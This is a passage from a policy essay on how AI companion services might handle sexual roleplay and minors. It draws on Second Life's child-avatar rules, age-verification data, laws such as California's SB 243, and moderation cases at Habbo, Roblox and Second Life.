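If a company bans this kind of fantasy but lets users murder people in their stories, it should be able to explain the difference. In *The gamer's dilemma*, the philosopher Luck (2009) asked why players accept virtual murder but not virtual child abuse, when neither has a real victim. He argued that either both are permissible or neither is, unless someone can find a moral difference between them.

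Luck's definitions fit AI characters better than they fit Second Life. As Danaher describes them, the player is a competent adult, and the virtual victim is controlled by the computer, not by another person. The killing must also be something that would count as murder in real life, so soldiers shooting at each other in a war game don't qualify.

He considered and rejected five ways out:

- **Social acceptance.** People do tolerate virtual murder more, but that is the attitude in need of a justification.
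- **Likelihood of real crimes.** The evidence is weak for abuse, and there is similarly inconclusive evidence about violent games. If virtual abuse turned out to reduce real abuse, this argument would recommend it.
- **Moral character.** Killing in a game may be a means of winning, as taking a pawn is in chess. But players also kill bystanders for no advantage, and a designer could make abuse a step towards winning.
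- **Unfair targeting.** Child abuse singles out a vulnerable group. So would a game about murdering one group, and a game in which the player molested people of every age would escape the objection.
- **The special status of children.** An offence against a child is worse than the same offence against an adult. It doesn't follow that molesting a child is worse than murdering an adult.

Later philosophers looked for a sixth way to distinguish virtual child abuse from virtual murder. Bartel argued that virtual child abuse is a form of child pornography, which virtual murder is not. Luck and Ellerby replied that this argument doesn't apply to a game that forces the act on players who take no sexual enjoyment in it. A companion app doesn't force such scenes on its users, so their reply does little to defend someone who asks a chatbot for one.

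In *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, Ali (2015) argued that killing usually serves the aims of a game, so we can infer little from it about what the player wants. Where a game has no such aims, the player has chosen the act for its own sake, and Ali thought murder and abuse would then both be unacceptable. Reeves tested this against the forum posts she studied and found that residents didn't reason that way. One woman wrote that she got great pleasure from incinerating people's avatars, and the others joked with her about it.

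The dilemma may be smaller than Luck supposed. Hemmingsen reports that *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma* (Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people about both acts and found that respondents considered both morally unacceptable. *Resisting the Gamer's Dilemma* (2022) proposes that the remaining difference may rest on non-moral norms.

An operator can write a rule before philosophers settle the debate. Bartel and Ali each point to a difference that matters in a companion app. People ask for sexual roleplay because they find it arousing, whereas a murder in a detective story usually serves the plot. This difference justifies treating most violent fiction differently from sexual fiction about children. But it doesn't show that a sexual fantasy about killing is harmless just because nobody in it is a child, so a company that allows one needs another reason.

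### What the law covers

American law treats invented images less severely than photographs of real abuse. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography because it violated the First Amendment. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. Duranske (2008), in *New Supreme Court Opinion Discusses Virtual Child Pornography Law*, quotes the relevant section, which covers drawings and cartoons and can apply in two ways:

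1. The image depicts a minor in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene.
2. The image is, or appears to be, of a minor in certain graphic sexual acts, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Obscenity has its own legal definition, from a 1973 case, which depends partly on community standards. Duranske thought Congress had drafted the section so that the obscenity provision would survive if a court struck down the other one.

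In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the court held that Congress could prohibit offers to supply images of real children. Justice Scalia, writing for a seven-to-two majority, added that "simulated child pornography will be as available as ever" if people offer and seek it as simulated. The court wasn't ruling on the 2003 provisions about drawings, so a company would be unwise to treat his remark as permission for obscene drawings.

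The words "appears to be" mean that giving an AI character an adult age may not protect a picture of it. The section covers visual depictions, so it applies more readily to a companion that has an animated body or generates images than to one that only writes, although general obscenity law can also cover text. Even in Second Life, it was uncertain whether the section applied. Reeves doubts whether a live encounter between avatars is an image that anyone can possess.

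German law was stricter, covering realistic depictions as well as real ones. In May 2007 a prosecutor in Halle told Report Mainz that the offence carried between three months and five years in prison. An operator with users in both countries can write separate rules or apply the stricter one everywhere. Linden Lab chose one rule for everybody and had little alternative, since its residents shared a single world.

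### Three tests of a character's age

The law and Second Life's rules between them suggest three ways to decide whether a character is a child.

**Stated age** is the number in the character's description, or the one a user supplies in the chat. It is quick to check and leaves no room for argument, but whoever writes the character chooses the number and can easily change it. If stated age decided the matter, a user could make any child character acceptable by writing that the character is an adult. Few people have an innocent reason to give a character in a sexual scene an age under 18, so a stated age under 18 should be enough to end the scene. If the stated age is 18 or over, the operator should still check other signs of the character's age.

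**Appearance to a reasonable observer** is the main test in Linden Lab's current definition. The observer judges a pictured character by its face and body proportions, and a text-only character by its written description. The test catches child characters who are given a false adult age, but it is unreliable with stylised art and can be unfair to adults who look young.

**Manner with setting** covers how the character talks, what role it has and where the scene takes place. OpenSimWorld, a directory of smaller virtual worlds, lists one world's version of this test. That world's moderators ask whether an avatar has a childlike face, size or clothes, and whether it speaks or acts like a child "based on the circumstances". The world also bans furniture with sexual animations from playgrounds. These details can settle a case when a picture can't, but they take more work to judge, and adults sometimes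 use baby voices too.

The same page lists national average heights to help decide who is adult-sized, but it gives the average Danish man's height as five feet, which is far too low. A moderator who relied on that figure would let through many child characters. A numerical limit still depends on someone choosing the right number, even though it looks more objective than a reasonable observer's judgment.

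None of the three tests is good enough alone. A workable rule is to stop sexual roleplay at once if the character's stated age is under 18. Otherwise, the rule bars it if a reasonable observer would think the character was a child, judging by body, speech, role and setting together. A child's body is enough by itself to bar it. The table applies this rule to four characters whose age is unclear.

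| Character | Stated age | Appearance | Manner with setting | Sexual roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youthful-looking companion said to be an adult, such as Ani, which xAI added to Grok in 2025 | Adult | Open to dispute, because the anime style makes adults look young | Romantic partner, though a scene could make her childlike | Allow only while body and manner both stay adult |
| Ageless, toy-like mascot | None | A toy or creature, not a child | Depends on how it talks and what role it has | No bar on grounds of age, unless it talks or lives like a child |
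| Known child character declared grown up | Adult, but newly so | Usually that of the child people remember | Often keeps the original's school, family and habits | Refuse, unless the original work has an adult version and the character matches it |
| Ancient being with a child's body | Adult many times over | Child | May be entirely adult | Refuse |

Stated age fails most clearly as a test when a character is said to be centuries old but looks like a child. In a sexual scene, the user is still looking at or reading about a child's body, even though nobody in the story is under 18. This reasoning doesn't apply to every small creature. The Second Life Wiki counts a vampire or an animal as a child avatar if it presents as young, but not necessarily a fairy or a "tiny", since those can be small without being children.

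People who have watched a cartoon ten-year-old for years will still see a ten-year-old when someone changes the age in her description. But some stories follow their characters into adulthood, and it would be hard to defend a rule that treats the adult hero of such a series as a child.

Ani is the hardest of the four because reasonable people can disagree about whether she looks like an adult. Anime artists often give adults large eyes and smooth faces, and a rule against those features would exclude much of the genre. But xAI controls her design and could make her look unmistakably adult. An operator that wants a companion to be available for sexual roleplay has little excuse for leaving the character's age unclear, since it can easily settle the question before launch. The same is true of a mascot like Meta's Jolly, since the operator could simply decide that sexual roleplay isn't part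 of the character.

### What a single childlike sign would catch

A cautious operator that refuses sexual roleplay whenever a character shows any childlike sign can wrongly bar many adult characters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its rule lists six signs: short stature, a round face, school clothes, a soft toy, a high voice and a babyish nickname. If each sign appears independently in 5 per cent of adult characters, then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, have at least one. On a service with a million adult characters, the rule would wrongly bar about 265,000.

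A rule that required two signs would flag only about 3 per cent of the adult characters. If each sign appears in 60 per cent of characters who really are childlike, the single-sign rule would flag 99.6 per cent of them and the two-sign rule about 96 per cent. In practice, signs tend to appear together, so the gap between the rules would be smaller, but a single sign would still be a poor reason to refuse.

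A rule that relied on a count of signs would catch people much like those Second Life's managers turned away: short women, wearers of a particular fashion, and couples with silly names for each other. Refusing them amounts to accusing them of being interested in children. An operator can use the count to choose which characters to examine, then leave the decision to a person or model that considers the whole character.

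The model or a separate monitor has to apply the tests during the scene as well as when a creator publishes the character, because a character can come to seem younger in the middle of a conversation. The user might mention a school, the model might respond with a teenager's vocabulary, and after ten messages a character who passed review as a 25-year-old seems like a teenager, even though nobody has changed her stated age.

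A company can also build in something like the modesty layer. If it supplies a child character for innocent stories, it can disable romantic and sexual modes for that character and prevent the image generator from showing it undressed. Neither measure requires the model to judge the user's intentions.

### The rules AI companies have written

AI companies state the general prohibition firmly. Muse's terms ban child sexual abuse material, as 林 reported. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ruled out sexual content involving minors, even in fiction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, lists generating child sexual abuse material among the few things the model must never do, whatever its instructions.

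It is harder to tell whether these prohibitions cover the ancient being or the grown-up cartoon child. "Child sexual abuse material" clearly covers sexual photographs of real children, but companies and countries disagree about how far the term extends to fictional children. "Involving minors" covers fiction, but someone still has to decide whether the character is a minor. Linden Lab faced about the same problem in November 2007.

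Companies write more detailed rules but usually keep them private. Meta's internal chatbot standards, which Reuters revealed in August 2025, included the passages that allowed "sensual" chats with children. The standards forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that age limit left teenagers with less protection. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages allowing "sensual" chats mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

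Those passages concerned the age of the *user*, which none of the three tests addresses. A chatbot can play a character who is clearly an adult while talking to a 14-year-old. Linden Lab's wording for Second Life was too vague for residents to follow. Meta's was specific enough for a contractor to apply consistently, but the standard it set was indefensible.

Linden Lab also had a private casebook, which staff used to keep their decisions consistent. One of its executives described it to Engadget as "a huge wiki page dealing with every known complaint". Sellers whose approved skins disappeared from the shops couldn't consult it. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a complete list of signs would help people evade the rule. But an operator can publish a few decided examples on each side of the line without revealing the whole method. Linden Lab did something similar in 2024 when it released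 pictures of an acceptable modesty layer. If Meta had published the examples in its standards, outsiders would probably have objected to them long before a reporter obtained the document.

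## Separating adults from minors

An operator that lets adults roleplay sexually has to keep children out, whatever its rules about characters, so it needs a way to tell which users are children. In Second Life, Linden Lab first tried a separate world for teenagers, then a separate continent for sexual content, with an account check before entry.

### A world for teenagers

Second Life initially admitted only adults. In 2005 Linden Lab added the Teen Grid, a parallel world for 13- to 17-year-olds, and barred adults from it. This protected teenagers about as thoroughly as an operator can. They couldn't wander into a sex club because the grids weren't connected, and an adult stranger generally had to lie about his age to enter the Teen Grid.

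But the Teen Grid had few residents to build things. By August 2010 it had fewer than 225 regions, against more than 31,000 on the main grid, according to THE Journal's *The End of the Virtual World* (2010). Organisations owned about 125 of the Teen Grid's regions. About 20 schools had land there and taught roughly 2,300 students a semester. Linden Lab also had to adapt each improvement for both grids, and said this had slowed progress for everybody.

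That month Philip Rosedale, the chief executive, told about 300 users at a convention in Boston that the Teen Grid would close at the end of the year. He didn't regret letting teenagers in, but he thought it was a mistake to build two grids that couldn't share content, because this cut the teenagers off from most of what people had made.

Linden Lab moved the 16- and 17-year-olds to the main grid, which now had filters and ratings. It shut out the 13- to 15-year-olds and promised to store their avatars and belongings until they turned 16. Peggy Sheehy, a school librarian in New York who had set up 2,400 student accounts and trained 45 teachers, called the Teen Grid's closure "a tragic error". It came in the middle of the American school year. Some schools considered OpenSim, free software for running a similar world, but a consultant who had built many of the Teen Grid's school projects told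 THE Journal that OpenSim was almost as good as Second Life had been seven years earlier.

Linden Lab later relaxed its age restriction slightly. Hypergrid Business reported that the company let children as young as 13 onto the main grid, but only into the educational regions they were associated with. The change suited classes with a teacher but didn't help a 14-year-old who had joined alone.

### A continent for adults

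In March 2009, while the Teen Grid was still open, Linden Lab announced that it would also divide the main grid. It added an Adult rating to its two existing ratings and built a continent called Zindra, which opened on 15 June. Linden Lab's *Adult-oriented content controls FAQ* said that both educators and sellers of adult content had asked for a more predictable world. AFP's *Second Life to banish racy content* (2009) linked the change to the company's hopes of attracting schools, conferences and business. The plan was also meant to keep minors out, although they were already prohibited from using the main grid.

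The rule depended on publicity. A business that advertised sexual content had to be in an Adult region, while a private home with a sex bed could stay where it was. A strip club could remain in a Mature region if it had no back rooms for sex and kept certain words out of its search listing, according to Second Life Wiki's *History/Adult Content FAQ*, which residents compiled. Moderators therefore didn't have to find out what people did at home. The rule also relied on the search engine to keep adult content separate. Residents worked out that seven words returned no results for anyone and that 65 more worked only for people who had switched on adult results.

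Linden Lab offered affected businesses free land on Zindra, but the owners still had to rebuild on different terrain, tell their customers and replace every saved link to the old address. About 850 asked to move. Zindra's original 157 regions were too few, so the company added more in July. In under three months, residents wrote nearly 18,000 posts in the forum threads listed in Second Life Wiki's *History/Adult content*.

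Most of the adult trade seems to have ended up outside Zindra. On 1 November 2009, there were 1,325 private Adult regions and only 348 on the mainland, mostly on Zindra, so about four in five were outside the continent. The owner of a private estate could simply change its rating. Qie Niangao, a resident, later wrote in *Zindra and Adult Content* that only a small minority of adult ventures were on Zindra and that not everything there was adult. The rating and the account check evidently accounted for most of the separation between adults and minors, whether or not a region was on Zindra. That is encouraging for AI companies, which have no equivalent of a separate continent.

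The arrangement may have given adults some freedom. Engadget's *Second Life moves to 1.23, opens adult continent, allows more content* (2009) reported that the new rating allowed more extreme sexual and violent material than before, provided it stayed inside the zone and involved no child avatars. Linden Lab, however, insisted that it wasn't changing the kinds of content it permitted.

### The check at the border

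Residents could enter Adult regions if they had payment details on file or passed an identity check run by an outside company, Aristotle. Neither was strong evidence of age. When Linden Lab announced the plan, Engadget (2009) pointed out that people of all ages could get some form of credit card. Aristotle compared what residents typed with government records, but apparently didn't check that the details belonged together. modemworld.me's *LL revises SL age verification* describes people passing with a valid social security number and the name Elvis Presley, and others with an old address and an expired passport. Some adults failed the check, and the blogger had to repeat it twice after passing.

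The check also frightened people off. Residents objected to entering passport and social security numbers, and rumours spread that Aristotle would sell the data or use it for political mailings. By the blogger's account, Linden Lab received only a yes or no, and neither company stored what residents had entered.

Linden Lab eventually replaced the check with a form where residents entered their date of birth and ticked a box to confirm it. In July 2012 it removed the form too, and relied on the birth date people had given at registration. Adults no longer had to disclose anything sensitive, but a 16-year-old could pass as an adult by registering with a false birth date.

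### Ways of establishing an age

Regulators have since become stricter. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, doesn't accept a stated birth date as an effective check for pornography. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists seven methods that it considers capable of being highly effective:

- matching a face to an identity document
- estimating age from a face
- confirming it through a bank
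- confirming it through a mobile network
- checking a credit card
- estimating age from the use of an email address
- using a digital identity service

Between July and December 2025, 32 services completed 69 million age checks in the United Kingdom, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Estimating age from a user's face was the method they offered most often.

Documents and bank records establish age fairly precisely, but some adults don't have them and others won't share them. Eight in ten current or former users of online pornography told Ofcom they were uncomfortable proving their age with a credit card. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) identifies the lack of paperwork as the main advantage of estimating age from a face, but rates the method's assurance as low to medium.

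Some companies infer age from how an account behaves, without asking the user. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, announced in September 2026 that more than 90 per cent of its users wouldn't have to confirm their age, because it had already estimated their age group from signals such as how long the account had existed and which communities it belonged to. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some systems of this kind and thinks some may have missed large numbers of children. It wants services to replace or supplement them unless the services can prove that the systems work.

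### How much an estimate can be wrong

Suppose a face scan is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 3 years. About two thirds of its estimates will then fall within 3 years of the truth. The chance that somebody of age *a* passes a bar set at age *T* is:

P(pass) = 1 − Φ((T − a) / 3)

With the threshold at 18, a 16-year-old passes if an age-estimation scan overestimates their age by at least two years, which happens about 25 per cent of the time. An operator can raise the threshold to 25 and ask everybody who scans below it for stronger proof. Ofcom calls this higher threshold a challenge age, after the shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification.

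| Bar | 16-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 23-year-olds who must show proof | 30-year-olds who must show proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25% | 37% | 5% | Almost none |
| 21 | 5% | 9% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 75% | 5% |

A high age threshold stops nearly all 16-year-olds, but it also requires three quarters of 23-year-olds to show identification, such as a passport. If they give up, a companion service loses many of its legitimate young adult customers.

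A standard deviation of 3 years is somewhat optimistic. It corresponds to an average error of about 2.4 years on a bell curve, but *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* cites errors of 3 to 5 years for teenagers even among the best systems of 2024. With an average error of 4 years, the standard deviation would be about 5, and a 16-year-old would get past a bar of 25 about 3.6 per cent of the time.

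Newer systems do better. NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tests them, and the lowest false-pass rate in its Challenge 25 test was 1.7 per cent in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The test images are mostly official ones, such as visa photographs and police mugshots, according to NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026). A teenager trying to look older in front of a phone may be harder to judge.

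Operators also shouldn't let people retry a scan until they pass. If the errors in each scan were independent, a 16-year-old allowed five attempts at the 18 bar would get through 77 per cent of the time. The real figure should be lower, because the same face tends to produce similar errors. Operators can average several images instead. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) tested this with photographs of the back of the hand. Averaging four images instead of using one reduced the share of 16- and 17-year-olds who passed from 6 per cent to zero. But only about 48 per cent of adults passed either way, so more than half would have needed another check.

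### When strangers can talk to each other

Roblox, a platform where users build and play each other's games, requires an age check before people can chat freely, and restricts who can talk to whom by age group. This is harder than keeping minors away from a sexual chatbot, because a mistake in either direction can do harm. A 14-year-old misclassified as an adult can end up talking to adults, and a 20-year-old misclassified as a 15-year-old can end up talking to children.

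Raising the age threshold can't solve this. With the same standard deviation of 3 years, a scan would put about 25 per cent of 20-year-olds below 18 and 95 per cent below 25. If the platform treated everybody below the threshold as a minor, a threshold of 25 would group nearly all 20-year-olds with children. People near a boundary should either get a second check or be kept out of chat with strangers.

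By 31 January 2026, 45 per cent of Roblox's 144 million daily users had completed an age check, and 35 per cent of those were under 13, according to the advertising news site PPC Land. That is about 23 million young children. The checks have at least given Roblox a much better idea of how old its users are. ABC7 San Francisco's *Roblox launches 3 age-based account tiers worldwide* (2026) reported that Roblox extended three account types, Kids, Select and Standard, worldwide in June.

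The effect on safety is less clear. *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in August Australia's online safety regulator found Roblox still allowed adults to contact children after years of promises to stop it. Parents would want to know whether fewer adults are approaching children, which a count of completed checks doesn't measure.

Roblox has been more open about what the checks cost it. Its *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026) blamed them for slowing growth more than expected, because users who hadn't completed one could no longer communicate freely. In the third quarter, its bookings (roughly, what users spent) were 12 per cent lower than a year earlier. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) suggested that the safety tools had reduced engagement, but two exceptionally popular games had also inflated the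 previous year's figures, and nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

### AI companions and their youngest users

The operator of an AI character has to worry about children posing as adults, but not about adults posing as children to meet a child. At first, several companies did very little to stop children from passing as adults.

Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, claimed to exclude minors. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority announced a fine of €5 million, partly because Luka had no age check when the authority intervened in early 2023. The authority also considered Luka's later age check inadequate. Meta's Muse is also for adults only, and the Italian decision suggests that stating this in the terms of service won't satisfy a regulator.

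In late 2024, Character.AI gave teenagers their own version of its model, with tighter limits on romantic and sexual replies. Less than a year later, it decided this wasn't enough. It first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended that chat for them on 25 November 2025 and offered them tools for making stories and videos instead. It also began estimating users' ages from their activity, with outside checks for people who disputed the result.

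OpenAI planned to use age checks to permit more content for adults, but it introduced the checks and delayed the content. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" that December. OpenAI moved the date to early 2026, then postponed the feature again in March. In the meantime it introduced a system that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and lets adults correct a mistake with a selfie or an identity document. PCWPlus reported that OpenAI's Dots agents still refused sexual conversation in October 2026.

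### What the law asks for

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, allows minors to use companion chatbots but sets rules for operators who know that a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the character is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user or directly telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

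The wording leaves two gaps. The first is a written sexual scene between a teenager and a character, which contains no images and might never include the character telling the teenager to do anything in real life. The second is that the duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never checks ages may have fewer duties than one that does. Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI gives companies a reason to check, because the judge let her complaint about missing age checks go ahead.

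California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, including engaging in sexual talk. Newsom feared that the restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using such products. He was probably right about the effect, since no company can guarantee what a language model will write, but the bill's supporters might reply that this uncertainty is a reason to keep children away.

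New York's companion law doesn't require age checks. Since November 2025 it has required services to remind all users that the character isn't human, and to have a procedure for any who express suicidal thoughts. China's approach depends heavily on knowing users' ages. Its rules for human-like companion services took effect in July 2026. In a December 2025 draft of those rules, the internet regulator proposed a special mode for minors and required a guardian's consent before a service could offer them emotional companionship. Services would also have to identify likely minors, switch them to that mode and let them appeal.

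Rules that apply to all users avoid the errors of face scans, but they can only include restrictions that adults will put up with. Most adults will accept a break reminder but not a ban on romance, so operators who want to sell romance return to age checks.

### A zone without a place

A virtual world can put sexual content on a separate continent, but an AI product has to separate it with a setting, an account type, a character or a model.

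**A setting** is the easiest option to add. The user switches adult content on, much as residents of Second Life do, and the service changes the instructions to the model. This protects minors only if the service checks the user's age. VRChat, a virtual world that many people visit with headsets, plans to lock its filter for "Sexually Suggestive" content on for anyone who is under 18 or hasn't proved otherwise. These users will see a placeholder where the content would be. The filter depends on creators labelling what they upload. A chatbot's scenes can't be labelled in advance, because the model writes them during the conversation.

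**An account type** ties the limits to a person and applies them in every conversation, including those with user-made characters, as Roblox's three tiers do. Its main weakness is that someone else can use the account, so a younger brother who picks up an adult's phone gets the adult's version. An operator can check the user's age again before sexual roleplay begins, but this annoys the adult every time.

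**A separate character** for each age group is easier for users to understand. A company might offer teenagers a cheerful homework companion and reserve a romantic one for adults. But both may run on the same model, and either can drift from its system prompt. Children may also see jokes about the adult companion on social media without having an account.

**A separate model** for teenagers offers the strongest barrier, since the company can train it to refuse sexual roleplay whatever the prompt contains. This is the closest equivalent to the Teen Grid, and as with the Teen Grid, the company has to test and update two products. The one for teenagers earns less, so it may fall behind. The Teen Grid's other problem, emptiness, would mostly not arise, because a teenager can enjoy the model without thousands of others building a world first.

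None of these options removes the need to establish age, but an operator could make the safe version the default and ask for proof of age only from people who want the adult version. People could then get help with an essay without a face scan, and an adult wrongly classified as a minor would lose access to romantic roleplay rather than the whole service. VRChat takes this approach with its filter, and admits that it does so partly because checking everyone everywhere would cost more than it can easily afford.

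### Shutting minors out

There are good reasons to exclude minors. A teenager's chats with a companion are private, so nobody may notice if something goes wrong. Operators can't promise that a model will keep to its limits over months of conversation. Adults who test these products choose to take that risk, but a 13-year-old may not recognise it. Excluding minors also gives staff a rule they can apply without judging each scene.

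Evidence from pornography sites suggests that age checks deter children from the sites that use them. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8 per cent visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and most visits lasted only seconds. Among the five children who had also visited pornography sites in an earlier round of tracking, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks.

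But the other half reached sites without checks. One 14-year-old who had visited only Pornhub in the first round went to 25 sites in the second. Nationally, sites that introduced checks lost visitors, and some without them became more popular. Five children are too few to measure how many switch, but a shift to sites without checks is what critics of exclusion would expect.

Whether exclusion helps depends on how many children move and on what they find. If a share *m* of excluded children goes to another service, exclusion reduces the total harm only when:

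m × harm on the new service < harm on the old one

If half of the blocked children move to another service, that service has to be more than twice as harmful to outweigh the benefit. Pornography sites are probably much alike, so checks that stop half the children are worthwhile. AI companions vary more. A teenager who leaves a large company's restricted character might find one with no limits, no procedure for responding to suicide risk and no way to report a problem, or might run an open model on a home computer, where no operator is watching. The children who move may also be the most attached and the most at risk, so a calculation based on the average child may slightly understate the harm.

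Children who don't move also lose something when they are excluded. The Teen Grid's pupils lost classes and things they had built, though most had presumably never been in danger. Some teenagers use AI characters to practise a language or write fantasy stories, and a ban on all open-ended chat stops these uses as well as romantic roleplay.

The case for excluding minors seems strong for a companion whose main attraction is sexual or romantic, because little would be left for them without that content. For a general character that can also flirt, a teenage version without romance is probably better, provided the company tests it as thoroughly as the adult version. Researchers could use Ofcom's method of following a panel of children before and after a change to find out where Character.AI's teenagers went and whether they were better off there.

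## Enforcing the rules: detection, sanctions and appeals

Once an operator has let adults in and kept most children out, it still has to detect rule-breaking and decide how to respond. Suppose a man in a romantic scene with an AI companion described as 25 mentions her old school. The character starts to answer like a teenager, and monitoring software flags the conversation.

The operator first decides how urgent the flag is, because a hint that a real child is in danger should come first. Someone then has to read enough of the conversation to judge whether it broke the rule, and whether the user or the model steered it that way. The operator can dismiss the case, warn or ban the user, call the police or change the model. If the user appeals and wins, the operator should also check whether the same mistake affected other people.

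### Habbo turns off all speech

Habbo, the cartoon hotel for teenagers, had about 10 million visitors a month in 2012. Channel 4 News' *Should you let your child play in Habbo Hotel* reported that Rachel Seifert, a producer posing as a young girl, had visited it 50 times over two months. She encountered explicit sexual chat each time, and strangers asked her within minutes to move to a webcam. Channel 4 also found two men recently convicted of abusing dozens of children they had befriended on Habbo.

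Sulake, the company behind Habbo, replied that it had more than 225 moderators tracking 70 million lines of conversation a day, or about 311,000 lines each. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours would read only 28,800, so software or users had to point the moderators to nearly everything they read. A year earlier, a British child protection agency had given Habbo an award for safe design.

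Sulake later searched its stored chat logs and found that 3.7 per cent of users had taken part in inappropriate chat, its chief executive, Paul LaFontaine, said in GamesBeat's *Habbo's CEO calls for online safety coalition in wake of sex-chat crisis*. This can be consistent with Seifert's 50 bad visits out of 50, because a small share of offenders can spoil almost every visit. If such users were spread evenly, a room of 50 people would contain at least one of them about 85 per cent of the time. They probably also sought out newcomers who looked young.

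The report aired on 12 June, and Sulake silenced all chat worldwide the next day. The investment firm Balderton Capital had already given up its 13 per cent stake. On 14 June Engadget's *Habbo chat disabled as another investor pulls out* (2012) reported that 3i, which owned 16 per cent, was leaving too. Tesco, WH Smith and GAME stopped selling Habbo's gift cards.

Chat returned in stages, according to the fan-run Habbo Wiki. The Finnish hotel was first, on 21 June, with chat limited to a list of approved words. The list had about 850 words, according to Habbox's *The beginning of the Great Unmute*, and any other word appeared as a row of padlocks. Users had to answer all five questions in a safety quiz correctly before they could use the approved words. The largest English-language hotel got the limited chat on 6 July. Free chat began to return on 17 July and reached the last hotel on 2 August.

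The approved list left out ordinary words such as "haircut", "volume" and "their", and it allowed "Joey" but not "Joe". The system also blocked most numbers, probably to stop children from giving their ages. Sulake let users propose additions, and because it had started in one small country, it could fix some of the faults before they reached everybody.

The shutdown hurt Sulake's business. About 1,200 people were online during the mute, down from 5,000, according to Habbo Wiki. GamesIndustry.biz's *Sulake* reported that revenue had recovered to 75 per cent of its earlier level by August, but that the company still cut 60 jobs. The Finnish telecoms firm Elisa took control the following February. LaFontaine gave no figure for inappropriate chat after the return, so it is hard to say how much silencing the other 96.3 per cent of users improved safety.

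Sulake also added software that checks users' behaviour over long periods for patterns associated with predators. This suits the problem better than a word list, which can't distinguish a friend who asks "do you have Skype?" from someone who has asked 30 children the same question that week.

An AI company facing a similar scandal can usually turn off romantic scenes, or one character, and leave the rest running. Sulake's staged return is still worth copying, because a company that first restores a feature to a small group will discover its "haircut" problem when it affects hundreds of people instead of millions.

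### Reports, sanctions and appeals in Second Life

Second Life relies more on residents to report violations. The reporter picks a category, describes what happened and can attach a screenshot. Linden Lab keeps the reporter's name confidential.

A columnist estimated in Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) that eight employees were handling more than 2,000 Second Life reports a day, which would have given them less than 90 seconds for each on 40-hour weeks. By June 2026 the number of reports had fallen to between 350 and 400 a day, and staff investigated them without passing them to AI tools, according to modemworld.me's *June 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting* (2026). At that volume, eight people working the same hours could spend about seven minutes on each report. There was still a backlog in July.

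Residents usually get a warning for a first violation, then a suspension, and lose their accounts only if they keep breaking the rules. For the most serious violations, such as sexual ageplay, Linden Lab can close an account immediately. It requires several verifiable pieces of evidence before it acts on an ageplay report. Staff finish investigating before they impose a penalty, although they may temporarily lock an account to keep it secure.

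At the May 2024 governance meeting, summarised by modemworld.me, Tommy Linden explained that a different member of staff treats each appeal as a new investigation, and a committee reviews it before the final decision. This is a sound design because people are often slow to see their own mistakes. An AI company wouldn't get this benefit if it sent appeals to the model that made the original decision.

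To protect the privacy of the accused, Linden Lab doesn't tell people who file reports what it decided, and they may assume that nothing happened. At a July 2026 meeting, staff gave residents four other explanations: the investigation might be unfinished, the evidence might have been too weak, Linden Lab might have taken less visible action, or the report might be stuck in the backlog (modemworld.me, *July 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting*, 2026).

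Residents also worry about organised false reports, which they call "AR parties" (for "abuse report"). After Linden Lab tightened its child avatar rules in 2024, it published an answer to people who feared losing an account because somebody had persuaded friends to report them. It said the number of reports might not matter, and Tommy Linden said mass reporting wouldn't lead to action or speed it up.

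But Linden Lab, in its reporting guide, asks everyone present at an incident to file a report, because several reports "underscore the seriousness" of it. Staff also use repeated reports to establish a pattern of behaviour. These positions are compatible if staff count evidence instead of complaints. Reports of three separate incidents contain more information than one report, but 30 copies of the same accusation do not. An operator can do this by merging all reports of an incident into one case and checking whether the people who filed them were there. Similarly, an AI company could give little weight to complaints about a published character from people who have never talked to it.

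The fear had an older cause. In April 2010 Linden Lab deleted the virtual campus of Woodbury University in California and blocked the accounts of several students and professors. A vigilante group called Justice League Unlimited, led by an avatar dressed as Superman, had blamed the campus for vandalism and lobbied Linden Lab to remove it. *The Top 20 Controversies and Scandals* quotes a notice from Linden Lab that cited "historical and recent events" without naming any. The university denied encouraging vandalism. Linden Lab may have had good evidence of its own, but because it refused to explain, the vigilantes' campaign looked as if it had worked.

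### Accusations against the enforcers

The pseudonymous Medium essay published in February 2024, before Linden Lab's new child avatar policy, accused several of the company's employees, some of them senior, of misconduct in Second Life and at work. It also complained about sexual products for child avatars in Second Life's online marketplace.

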